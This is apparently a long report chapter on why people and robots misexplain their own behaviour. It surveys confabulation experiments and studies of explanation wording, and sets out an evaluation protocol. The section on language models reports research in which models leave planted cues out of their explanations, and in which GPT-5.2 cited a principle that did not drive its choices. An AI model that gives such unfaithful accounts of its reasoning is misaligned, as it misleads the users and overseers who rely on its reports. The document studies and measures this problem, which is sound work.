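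Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would plausibly produce them, not by remembering how they decided, and that an outsider can do this equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant and estimated how much each fact had influenced their judgement. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed how such facts would influence theirs.

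The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses and the real effects of the facts. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
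| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades count, but the outsiders were right too, and their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is also useful for robots. If a program that knows only the scene and the action explains the robot's behaviour as well as the robot does, the robot's own account adds nothing.

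### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking survey shows that position influenced the group, but not which of the 52 people it influenced, so it can't show that any one person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked the person why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs. In three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

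Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including everything they reported later, the total was no more than 26 per cent. They were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked quite different. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards showed participants had not simply been afraid to mention something odd. In later work by the same group, people noticed no more than a third of swaps involving tastes and smells.

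Asking people why they chose a face they had rejected assumes something false, but most participants answered anyway. Some gave reasons that fit only the rejected face. For example, one person who had picked a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Raters who did not know which answers followed a swap found them no different in emotion, detail or confidence from answers about real choices. Participants questioned their own motives in only 5 per cent of answers after a swap.

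These results don't prove that people also invent their reasons for real choices, though Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a radical reading. The answers could sound alike because people invent both kinds, or because an invented answer is easy to model on a real one. Either way, listeners can't rely on confidence and detail to recognise a true reason. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Many researchers had cited that work but, according to the paper, none had turned it into a lasting programme of experiments.

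### When people are right about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their behavior correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. They expected accuracy to fall as time passes, because people forget what was present and rely on stock explanations instead. This is one reason to ask a person soon after the event.

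They also admitted several weaknesses. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Position may have been only one cause of the stocking choices, so someone who mentioned the fabric may have named another real cause. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Another problem is that each correlation in the job-application experiment seems to rest on only five averages, one for each fact. Critics later argued that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate, and a reanalysis of this experiment found evidence that people did have access to their own reasons.

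A more recent objection, from *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that the stocking survey tested people's knowledge of what caused their decision rather than their awareness of the process of deciding. A shopper could truthfully report comparing the fabrics and settling on the last pair, without knowing that its position had biased the comparison.

This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a robot's owner much. The owner wants to know the cause, and even a perfect account of the robot's planning would be the wrong answer if the charger had stopped the robot.

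The face experiment also produced some true reports. A few people who received the wrong photograph gave a reason that could only apply to their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. So people sometimes retain part of their real reason, even when the photograph in their hands contradicts it. The dispute is mostly about how often this happens, and no single percentage could settle it, because accuracy depends heavily on whether the real cause is one that people would think of.

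### Language models explaining their own answers

Researchers can run a similar experiment on a language model by planting a cue that changes its answer and checking whether its explanation mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that models often left out such cues and justified their answers on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that models that write out their reasoning before answering also often used a cue without mentioning it.

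Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared a Claude model's explanation of how it added two numbers with its internal activity. The model had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. Its explanation was a standard account of how such a task is done rather than a report of this calculation, which resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people.

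Planted cues have become less useful as a test because they are less likely to mislead newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In one example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the first judgement was based on age, a faithful explanation should help the observer predict the answer for a patient of a different age.

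The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the explanation removes a third of the errors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. On average, the explanations removed between 11 and 37 per cent of the errors, depending on the model.

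But in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on and cited a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so that principle didn't drive its choices. The stated principle resembles the respectable motive given for a dropped cup, except that the model had made a choice, whereas the cup was dropped by accident.

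An explanation can also help an observer predict behavior without being true, by describing a pattern that accompanies the real cause. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. This suggests they contain some information about the model that an unrelated model lacks, but most of the benefit remained with the replacements.

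The results are averages over yes-or-no questions about short written profiles, and the explanations helped much less with moral dilemmas than with diabetes. An average can't establish whether one particular answer is true, which is what a home robot's owner needs to know.

### Training a model to mention what influenced it

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can make these explanations more accurate. The method resembles the planted-cue test. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that he wanted to help. The researchers then insert "secretly", and the model answers that he wanted to take the credit. Since only that word has changed, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave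 the word out.

Researchers trained models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but their ordinary explanations still did not mention the inserted words that had changed their answers. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence when asked about it and still leave it out of its explanations.

In a second approach, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for mentioning an insertion in its explanation if the insertion had changed the answer, or omitting it if it hadn't. They measured the result as a correlation between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score zero. This is an advantage over tests that look only at influential cues, which would give full marks to a model that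 listed everything in the question.

| Type of insertion | Llama 3.1 8B after training | Qwen3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| A single neutral word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| A hint, such as what a teacher believes | 0.664 | 0.607 |

The models had started near zero, and the improvement carried over to sets of questions they had not trained on, but much less to other types of insertion. After training on neutral words, the Llama model scored 0.178 on hints. Training on hints did not help it with neutral words, and the Qwen model showed no comparable transfer in either direction. So the models learned something about reporting the type of influence they had trained on, but probably did not learn to report influences in general.

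The size of the improvement is uncertain. Before training, Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered, and they did not update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that the score may have risen partly because the models' decisions shifted to fit the old labels. Their paper also reports the same two scores on hints, 0.664 and 0.607, for both the "yes or no" training and reinforcement learning, which could be a reporting error. Both models are small, and nobody tested whether people could follow the new, shorter explanations.

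### When one model acts and another explains

In many robots, a language model writes the explanation while separate software, the controller, moves the robot. Like the outsiders in the job-application experiment, the language model may have information about the situation and the outcome but not about how the controller got from one to the other. Its explanation will tend to be right when the cause is one that people would expect, such as a closed door, and wrong when the cause is strange, for example if the controller stops whenever sunlight falls on a particular rug.

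Mayne and colleagues' results could make a separate narrator look better than it is. An outside model's explanations were nearly as useful as the model's own, but both were language models given the same written profile, and they had probably been trained on similar text. A language model has much less in common with a program that turns images into wheel movements, so its explanations of that program would probably be worse, though these experiments don't measure how much worse.

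Unlike the people in the psychology experiments, a narrator can have a log made during the decision, and it can report a cause recorded there without self-knowledge. Requiring it to base each cause on a log entry, and to give no cause when it can't, is probably the most useful safeguard against confabulation, though this wouldn't catch a faulty entry.

Using one model both to control a robot and to explain its actions might allow some self-knowledge, but it wouldn't guarantee it. The Claude model explained its own addition incorrectly. The mixed results on robots' reasoning traces are another reason not to assume that a model can correctly explain why it moved a robot.

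Engineers could in principle use Cheah and colleagues' reward to train a separate narrator. They could run the controller in a simulator with the charger connected and then disconnected, and reward the narrator for mentioning the charger only if the connection changed what the robot did. But the weak transfer between types of insertion suggests that practice with chargers and doors might not help the narrator recognise the effect of lighting. The maker would also have to repeat the tests after each controller update, since a condition that stopped the old version might not stop the new one.

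### Whether listeners notice

A false explanation could still be harmless if it sounded wrong to the owner. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people react to deliberately false explanations from a language model. The researchers asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5. The model suggested headlines with different kinds of explanation, and for some, the researchers had instructed it to give a false account of its reasoning.

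Participants first rated each response by itself from 1 to 5, including how far they agreed with "I trust this assistant." These ratings did not differ significantly between types of response, and average trust was close to 4 throughout. When participants later ranked groups of responses by how trustworthy they seemed, they placed responses with deliberately false explanations lower than those with ordinary ones.

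The ratings do not prove that people trusted every response equally, because a small difference could have gone undetected. The rankings don't show that people can recognise an unfaithful explanation either. Sharma and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's real reasoning. A model told to lie may also produce an odd or irrelevant explanation, and participants may have ranked it lower for that reason. The study measured what people said about trust, not whether they relied on the assistant.

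The separate ratings better reflect what the owner of a home robot experiences, since an owner usually hears one answer and has nothing to compare it with. A comparison would help only if the false answer sounded worse, but "I was charging" and "the kitchen door was shut" are both sensible reasons for not fetching coffee.

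## Putting the cause into words and pictures

Even when a robot's software finds the right cause, a badly chosen sentence can mislead the owner. The coffee robot's "I'm charging" is true, but an owner who hears only that may wait for a full battery when unplugging the robot would have worked at once.

### How much of the causal chain to tell

Someone plugged the robot in, the robot detected the connection, a safety rule blocked the command to drive, and the errand failed at its first step. The table gives three answers based on this chain of events.

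| Length | What the robot could say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "I can't drive while I'm plugged in." | That a safety rule is responsible and nothing is broken, why the rule exists, when someone connected the charger, the battery level |
| Medium | "I haven't gone to the kitchen because I'm plugged into my charger, and a safety rule stops me driving with the cable attached. If you unplug me, I should be able to go." | Why the rule exists, when someone connected the charger, the battery level |
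| Long | "Your coffee errand starts with a drive to the kitchen. My charger has been connected since nine, so my software blocked the drive. The rule keeps me from dragging the cable. My battery is at 30 per cent, but that made no difference. If you unplug me, I should be able to go." | Who plugged it in, the names of the programs and readings, whether anything else would have stopped the errand later |

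The medium answer is probably the best default because it names both the condition the owner can change and the rule that makes it matter. It uses "should" because the log records what stopped this attempt but not whether the kitchen door is open. It can safely leave out the battery level, which the long answer mentions only to prevent a likely wrong guess.

Some evidence suggests that a robot should explain the circumstances of a failure. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), non-experts had to choose a remedy after a robot failed to pick up or place an object. They did better when the explanation gave the context of the failure than when it named only the failed action. "I couldn't drive to the kitchen," for example, names only the failed action. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) reports that non-experts did best when the explanation also included what the robot had already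 done.

However, Sakai and Nagai's survey, *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, cites psychological research in which people preferred explanations with fewer causes. An owner may therefore like an answer that names one cause even when there are two, so designers can't decide which causes to leave out by asking people which version they like.

One way round the problem is to answer in layers. LeMasurier (2024) describes a method that sorts the parts of a behaviour tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. The robot gives a shallow answer first and adds detail if the user asks a follow-up question, which users preferred. The coffee robot could start with the medium answer and explain about the cable only if the owner asks why it matters.

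How much a robot should explain also depends on what is at stake. *REX* (2024) studied robots that change their own plans when they can't do exactly what a user asked. In an online study, 162 people reported more trust and satisfaction when the robot repaired its plan and explained the change, but the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair. A second study, with 24 people in person, found that the suitable explanation varied with the type and severity of the risk. For example, a robot needs to tell the user if it substitutes almond milk for cow's milk, but it hardly needs to mention bringing a blue mug instead of a white one.

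Apologies seem to add little to an explanation. *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024) compared explanations of a robot's navigation, and people generally gave high ratings to those that cited a constraint and low ratings to apologetic ones. The charger answer already cites a constraint, so adding "I'm so sorry" would probably just make it longer.

### Fixed sentences or generated ones

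The simplest way to word an answer is with a template, which is fixed wording with gaps to fill, such as "I couldn't [task] because [condition]. You can [remedy]." With phrases for 20 tasks and 30 conditions, this template could produce up to 600 answers, and a designer could check every phrase before the robot went on sale. A template also can't add a cause that it wasn't given. But it can sound stiff, it fits only questions of the expected form, and it has no phrase for a fault the designer didn't foresee.

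A language model can fit its wording to almost any question, but it is less dependable. Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* notes that language models often do not give consistently good answers when they explain robot logs. They can invent facts or ignore the format the designer asked for.

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* compared hand-written explanations with explanations generated by a trained model. Participants first watched simulated failures in a kitchen, without explanations. They then watched 12 failures in an office, with hand-written explanations, generated explanations or none. Hand-written explanations made people better at identifying a solution than no explanation did (p = 0.038). The improvement with generated explanations fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060), and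 there was no detectable difference between the two types.

The paper's conclusion that generated explanations were just as effective is too strong, because each group had only 12 to 15 people and the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The model also predates today's large language models, which write better but can make more things up.

Templates and language models can work together. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes *Templated vs. Generative*, a 2024 study by LeMasurier and colleagues, as a template-based approach that puts the robot's behaviour tree into the instructions for a language model. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues instead use an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the robot's world and how they relate, to supply the logic, and a language model to make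 the explanation sound natural.

Dividing the work this way seems right for a home robot, as long as the language model can't change the cause. The software could give the model the cause, the rule and the remedy as separate items, then reject any sentence that drops one or adds another and use the template instead. For a common cause that affects safety, a designer may as well use the template every time.

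### Beliefs and goals, or sensors and software

Suppose a robot puts a clean cup in the dishwasher. It could say "I thought the cup was dirty", as a person would, or "My camera classed it as dirty", which refers to its machinery.

People apparently expect something closer to the first. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025), 180 people in the UK each saw a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, which has an arm with a gripper; Nao, a small humanoid; or Nadine, a robot made to look like a woman. Their scores for human likeness in a public database of robots are 9.85, 45.92 and 96.95 out of 100, respectively. Each participant wrote the explanations they would expect that robot to give for 10 household actions, which made 1,800 explanations in all.

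Explanations implied a mental capacity 64 per cent of the time for HSR, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for Nadine. But Kopecka and Such counted these broadly. They included "The fridge was empty" because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge, and they counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire. Neither contains a word like "thought" or "wanted", so the percentages don't show how often people expect such words. Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, such as being "fed up of being inside", and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

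Appearance had a small effect, with a correlation of 0.18. People referred to sensors or scanning more often for HSR than for the other two robots. The more human the robot looked, the less often they cited an instruction from the user, perhaps because they were less likely to see it as a tool. These finer differences are tentative because Kopecka and Such tested many of them without a statistical correction, and the three robots differ in more than their human likeness. Kopecka and Such also point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful.

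There is still a good argument for belief words. "I thought the cup was dirty" tells anyone that the robot acted on information that may have been wrong, whereas "The cup was dirty" would repeat any mistake as fact. The owner can then answer "No, that one's clean" and correct the robot.

Goals can be just as informative. Sakai and Nagai imagine someone who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The robot could answer "how come?" by saying that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, or "what for?" by saying that it wants a cold drink to be ready when the user goes out later. They consider the second question particularly important. The coffee robot could answer it with "so that I don't drag the cable", but the owner still needs to hear about the plug.

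The argument against mental-state words is that listeners read too much into them. A person who saw a stain would also notice that the cup was cracked, but the robot's software might detect only stains. Kopecka and Such use the term "perceptual belief problem" for this mismatch between what a robot can perceive and what people assume it can. They suggest that plainer, more mechanical explanations might help when a robot's humanlike appearance makes people overestimate it. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) goes further, arguing that making robots imitate people may please users but make it harder for them to anticipate what a robot can do. It proposes teaching users some technical concepts instead.

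Mechanical wording can mislead too. If a robot says "My camera classed the cup as dirty," its owner might wipe the lens. But the camera only takes the picture, and the fault could be in the separate software that classes the cup, which may confuse a painted pattern with a stain.

Whether "I thought the cup was dirty" is a faithful explanation depends largely on how the robot works inside. A belief-desire-intention robot stores an entry such as "cup: dirty", and "I thought" can be a loose but faithful report of that entry. A vision-language-action model may have no such entry. If the same sentence comes from a narrator that watched the video, nobody has checked that the robot had the internal state it describes.

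"I thought" or "I took it for" seems acceptable when the log contains the mistaken fact, preferably with its source, as in "I thought the cup was dirty because of the brown pattern inside." Naming a sensor makes sense when the owner can do something about it, such as turn on a light. "I wanted" and "I felt" are harder to defend, because "my task was" or "the rule is" can give the same explanation without suggesting that the robot has needs.

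### Probabilities and other ways to express doubt

Software trained by reinforcement learning often gives each action a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward it will lead to. The explanation "I moved right because it has a Q-value of 0.621" may be accurate, but few people could use it.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, compared such answers with ones based on the chance of success. For example, the robot might say that moving right gave it an 89.7 per cent chance of reaching the table. People recruited online saw eight robot actions, on a simple grid, in two simulations and in videos of a real Nao robot. For each action, they received one of the two types of answer at random and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10. Half the answers were counterfactual, meaning here that they compared the robot's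 action with an alternative named in the question.

The analysis covered 183 people. The table shows the average ratings from the 84 who put their machine-learning expertise at 0 to 2 out of 10 and the 22 who put it at 8 or more.

| Type of answer | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value, one action | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-value, two actions compared | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, one action | 7.25 | 8.58 |
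| Probability, two actions compared | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Overall, non-experts rated the Q-value answers 1.94 and the probability answers 7.56. The gap is so large that it is hard to doubt, even though Cruz and colleagues tested only whether ratings differed from the middle of the scale, not whether the two types differed from each other. But an unexplained Q-value is a weak baseline, and almost any ordinary sentence might have scored higher.

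The non-experts' apparent preference for comparisons is less certain. The answers that made comparisons explained different actions from those that didn't, so people may have found those situations easier to follow. Cruz and colleagues did not measure understanding or trust, and participants never had to use an answer to do anything.

The probability answers also raise a question of faithfulness. A robot of this type typically picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a separate calculation produces the probability. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used is:

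probability of success ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q-value ÷ total reward) + 1, limited to between 0 and 1

If the total reward is 1, the formula converts a Q-value of 0.621 to 89.7 per cent, the figure in the robot's answer. It converts 0.1 to 50 per cent and 0.01 to zero. The formula keeps the actions in the same order as their Q-values, but the percentages depend on its shape. Before a robot tells people it has a 90 per cent chance of success, its maker should check that it succeeds about nine times in ten when it gives that figure.

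A chance of success is also different from confidence in an explanation. The robot may be sure that it took the left-hand route because that route had the better estimate, but unsure whether the route will work. At other times it may be unsure why it did something, such as stopping. Separating what the log shows from what it doesn't is then probably clearer than giving a percentage: "I stopped because my front sensor detected something close. I can't tell what it was."

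### Saying "I don't know"

There is little evidence on how a robot should word an abstention. HEXAR's reply that it didn't have enough information was honest, but it gave the owner no useful information. A better abstention would include what the log does contain: "I stopped in the hall for 20 seconds, but I have no record of why."

When a robot can't fully explain what it did, its wording should also show why. If either the dim light or the rug could have stopped it, the robot should name both and say it can't tell which. If it hasn't understood which event the owner means, it should ask. If it knows the reason but has to protect someone's privacy, it should say "I can't share that", because "I don't know" would be a lie.

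A robot that often declines to explain itself will annoy people, and designers will be tempted to make it guess. The robot could offer a guess if it says it is guessing and suggests a way to check: "I have no record of the reason. It may have been the rug, so you could try moving it and sending me again." The owner's test could establish the cause better than the log did.

### Adapting the answer to the listener

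An owner who has heard about the charger four times does not need the rule explained again. Gebellí and colleagues built a system that records what it has told each user and uses that record to shorten later explanations. After each answer, a language model lists what the user has presumably learned, such as "The robot cannot reach all objects on the table". When the user asks something new, the system searches the list for related items and estimates whether the user still remembers them.

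The estimate uses a forgetting curve, P = e^(−λt), where P is the chance that the user remembers the explanation, t is the time since it was given and λ sets how fast memory fades. If the chance is 90 per cent after a week, it is about 64 per cent after 30 days. The system uses the result to choose one of four instructions, which range from giving a complete explanation to giving a single sentence.

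The researchers compared three designs, which differ in what the system uses to search its memory. The first searches with the user's question, and the second with the summary of what the robot has been doing. In both, a single language model then writes the adapted answer. In the third, one model drafts a full explanation, the system searches with that draft, and a second model shortens the draft. The tests covered a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot, with 140 simulated conversations for each combination. A good system shortens explanations of familiar topics but not of new ones. The table shows how much shorter the answers became at the medium setting for how closely a memory had to match the search.

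| Search based on | Familiar topic, after a week | New topic, after a week | Familiar topic, after a month | New topic, after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's question | 35% | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| The robot's recent activity | 46% | 26% | 40% | 21% |
| A full draft explanation | 39% | 3% | 26% | 4% |

Only the third design made the distinction well. A question is a poor guide to the relevant memories because the same question can have different answers. The answer to "Why didn't you pick the apple?" may be that the apple was out of reach or that the robot never detected it. The draft already contains the answer, so it matches the right memories. Even so, at this setting the third design found only about half of the relevant memories.

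The third design also has a weakness not shown in the table. The second model receives the draft and the user's presumed knowledge, but not the robot's record, so it can't check its changes against what happened. Its instructions forbid changing the core idea but also encourage references to earlier conversations. Suppose the coffee robot's battery was flat last week, but today the robot is only plugged in. A rewrite such as "It's the charging problem again" would be short and personal, but the owner would think the battery was flat again and wait for hours.

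Gebellí and colleagues read a tenth of the explanations themselves and judged them truthful. They attribute this to the model's carefully prepared input, which contained only the root causes and relevant circumstances, whereas a real log would be messier. No users took part, so the study doesn't show whether anyone found the shorter answers clearer or had actually learned what the system assumed they had.

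To limit the damage, the software could keep the cause and the remedy unchanged and let the second model cut only the background. The owner should also be able to ask for the full version, since a person who has forgotten an explanation may not recognise a reference to it.

The forgetting rate can differ by type of user, and the paper's example is young and elderly adults. Setting it by age alone seems unwise, because many older owners will remember a charger well. Andriella, Vallès-Peris and colleagues (2026) explored what older adults want from explanations of a robot's failures, as preliminary work to guide later research. Evidence on children, and on people with impaired sight or hearing, appears to be still scarcer. Even without that evidence, it is clear that a spoken answer should not depend on a highlighted picture, as "this is what blocked me" does, and that everything the robot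 says aloud should also be available as text.

### Pictures and replays

A picture can quickly show what would take several sentences to describe. If the robot mistook a painted pattern for a stain, it can show its camera image with a box around the pattern. If it took a longer route than usual, it can show a map of the home with the usual route and the shut door marked. For the charger, a drawing of where the plug goes in would help an owner who doesn't know where to look.

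People may still prefer to hear an explanation. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, tested four ways of explaining four types of failure with 24 people in person. Participants preferred speech to non-verbal and visual cues because it seemed more like human behaviour, while projected images did about as well as other non-verbal cues. But a closed door on a map isn't meant to resemble human behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about whether the map would help.

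Replays are useful when the scene has changed, because a robot can't point at a cup that someone has since put away. *Mixed-Reality Robot Behavior Replay* (Han, Williams and Yanco, 2022) describes a system that shows a robot's past behaviour in mixed reality, which overlays computer images on the real room. The owner could watch the robot reach for the missing cup again. A replay shows what happened but not necessarily why, so it needs a caption that gives the cause. The replay should also mark anything the software filled in, or the owner could mistake a guess for something the robot recorded.

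Heat maps, which colour the parts of a camera image that most influenced a model's output, are less promising. Cruz and colleagues suggest that non-experts may find them hard to understand, though they didn't test this. In the coffee case, a red patch over the charging cable would show that this part of the image mattered, but not whether it made the robot stay or nearly made it go. It would also leave out any rule the robot followed. If the patch covered the wall socket too, the owner couldn't tell which of the two had mattered. An owner also usually sees only one heat map, while an engineer can compare dozens to find a pattern.

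The words and pictures in a robot's explanation can conflict. The robot might say that a door was shut while its map marks a chair in the hall. Raggioli and Rossi note that current methods neither check nor ensure that the parts agree. In their experiment, people watch robot failures and try to predict the reason from explanations whose parts may conflict. The obvious precaution is to generate the sentence and the picture from the same log entry.

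### Where simplifying becomes lying

Every answer a user can follow leaves something out, and some also mislead. Sakai and Nagai give three examples. In the first, a robot solves a hard mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains its solution to the user with a simple figure. In the other two, a robot breaks a cup and buys a new one. When asked why it bought the new one, it says "because the old cup was dirty" in one example and "because today is your birthday" in the other.

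The survey describes the figure as apparently unproblematic because it does no particular harm, but predicts that most people would be furious if they found out about the lie. It does not answer how much untruth people can tolerate from a robot, or whether it is ethical for a robot to lie at all.

It seems better to judge an answer by whether the stated cause made the difference than by whether the answer does harm, because a false answer can be harmless by luck. The old cup may have been dirty, and today may be the owner's birthday, but the robot would not have bought a cup if it hadn't broken one. Both answers are therefore false as explanations, even if the facts in them are true. "I broke the old one" is the right answer, although it leaves out how the cup slipped and which shop the robot used.

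The figure also falls slightly short by this test, because it shows why the solution is correct when the user asked how the robot found it. Someone who believed the robot worked from figures might expect it to fail on problems that can't be drawn. The robot can prevent this misunderstanding by saying, "I used a long formula, but here is an easier way to see that the answer is right."

Leaving out a detail can mislead even when every word is true, as with "I'm charging", because listeners fill gaps with the most obvious assumption. A designer can fairly cut a detail if the owner would do the same thing without it, but has to keep it if, for example, the owner would otherwise wait for the battery instead of pulling the plug.

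A robot rarely needs to lie, because it can decline to answer. If a daughter has sent it out for her father's surprise present and he asks where it has been, it can say "Someone asked me not to tell you." Some people would allow a robot kind lies, as they allow them between friends. Sakai and Nagai accept that accurate explanations don't always build trust between people, but warn that if a robot only told lies, its explanations would be worthless.

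## Testing whether the explanation is true

An evaluator can check a robot's explanation only if they know the real cause from another source. The surest way to know the cause is to create it. For example, an evaluator could plug in the charger so that the robot can't move, ask it for coffee, and then ask why it didn't move.

1. Choose faults of many kinds and write down the true cause of each before running the robot. Add some tasks in which nothing goes wrong.
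2. Run every task and save the complete record, so that competing explanation programs can work from the same recordings.
3. Ask about each recording in three ways: vaguely ("What happened?"), specifically ("Why didn't you bring my coffee?") and with a false assumption ("Why did you spill my coffee?").
4. Split each answer into single claims.
5. Have people outside the project compare each claim with the record, without telling them which program produced it.
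6. Count answers such as "I don't know" separately from true and false ones.
7. Repeat some of the tasks after changing only the cause that the robot named, and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Choosing the faults

The 20 situations that Love and colleagues staged for HEXAR are a good model for the first two steps. They took categories of situation from an earlier study of when people want explanations, then looked for cases of each in the robot's own modules. To an owner, the charger case looks much the same as one in which someone has left the joystick controller enabled, which also overrides navigation. A test should include such pairs, because a program that guesses from appearances will get at least one situation in each pair wrong.

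The tasks without a fault catch programs that always report one. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of robot arms, asking only whether each attempt had succeeded. One model, RoboFAC-7B, recognised every failure in a set that contained only failures. But it answered "failure" to almost everything, so it scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on the other sets, where guessing would score 0.50.

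Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a question about a spill could influence the next answer. A robot passes the question with the false assumption only if it corrects that assumption, for example by replying that it has no record of a spill and never left its charger.

### Scoring one claim at a time

Suppose the coffee robot answers, "I couldn't go because I was charging and the hall was dark." The sentence contains four claims that a scorer can check separately.

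| Claim | What the record contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was charging | Charger connected | Supported |
| Charging stopped it from going | Drive command blocked by the charging rule | Supported |
| The hall was dark | Hall light off | Supported |
| Darkness stopped it from going | No check of the light before the command was blocked | Contradicted |

The third and fourth claims need separate rows because a fact can be true without being the reason the robot acted. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deals with a related problem in longer texts, where individually correct facts combine into a false account.

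Splitting an answer into single claims is hard. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines a single claim as one that can't be divided further without losing meaning and that a reader can verify without the surrounding text. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives more practical instructions, such as dividing sentences at "and" and keeping all names and numbers. Even so, *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) reports that people and language models disagree substantially about how many facts a text contains. It is therefore best to split each answer once and give all the scorers the same list of claims.

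The evaluator should count the whole answer as false if it contains any contradicted claim, and record separately whether it names the root cause. This is better than reporting only the percentage of true claims, because a robot that states the date, the request and its battery level before giving a false cause could score 80 per cent. The evaluator can also give partial credit for identifying the right part of the robot. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of faults in cloud computing, scores the location and the type of a fault separately, then counts the answers that get both right.

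Love and colleagues marked HEXAR's answers themselves and rarely disagreed. Outsiders probably will disagree more. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked single facts against medical reviews and gave the same verdict 69 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

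A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The doctors' kappa was 0.52, which implies that they would have agreed about 36 per cent of the time by chance alone.

Written rules help raters agree. *FECT* (2025), which covers interpretive claims about customer-service calls, reports that a step-by-step guideline raised agreement from a level usually called "fair" to a kappa of 0.58. *RoboQuest* (2026) sorts robot failures by where they began, using the first matching rule from a fixed list. Its developers released the rules and every label, so an outsider can dispute a particular label, which is much more useful than having only an average.

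### Changing the cause and running the task again

A record may be wrong or incomplete, so the evaluator should also test some explanations directly. If the robot says it didn't move because it was plugged into its charger, the evaluator unplugs the robot, changes nothing else and repeats the request. If the robot still doesn't move, being plugged in was at most part of the reason.

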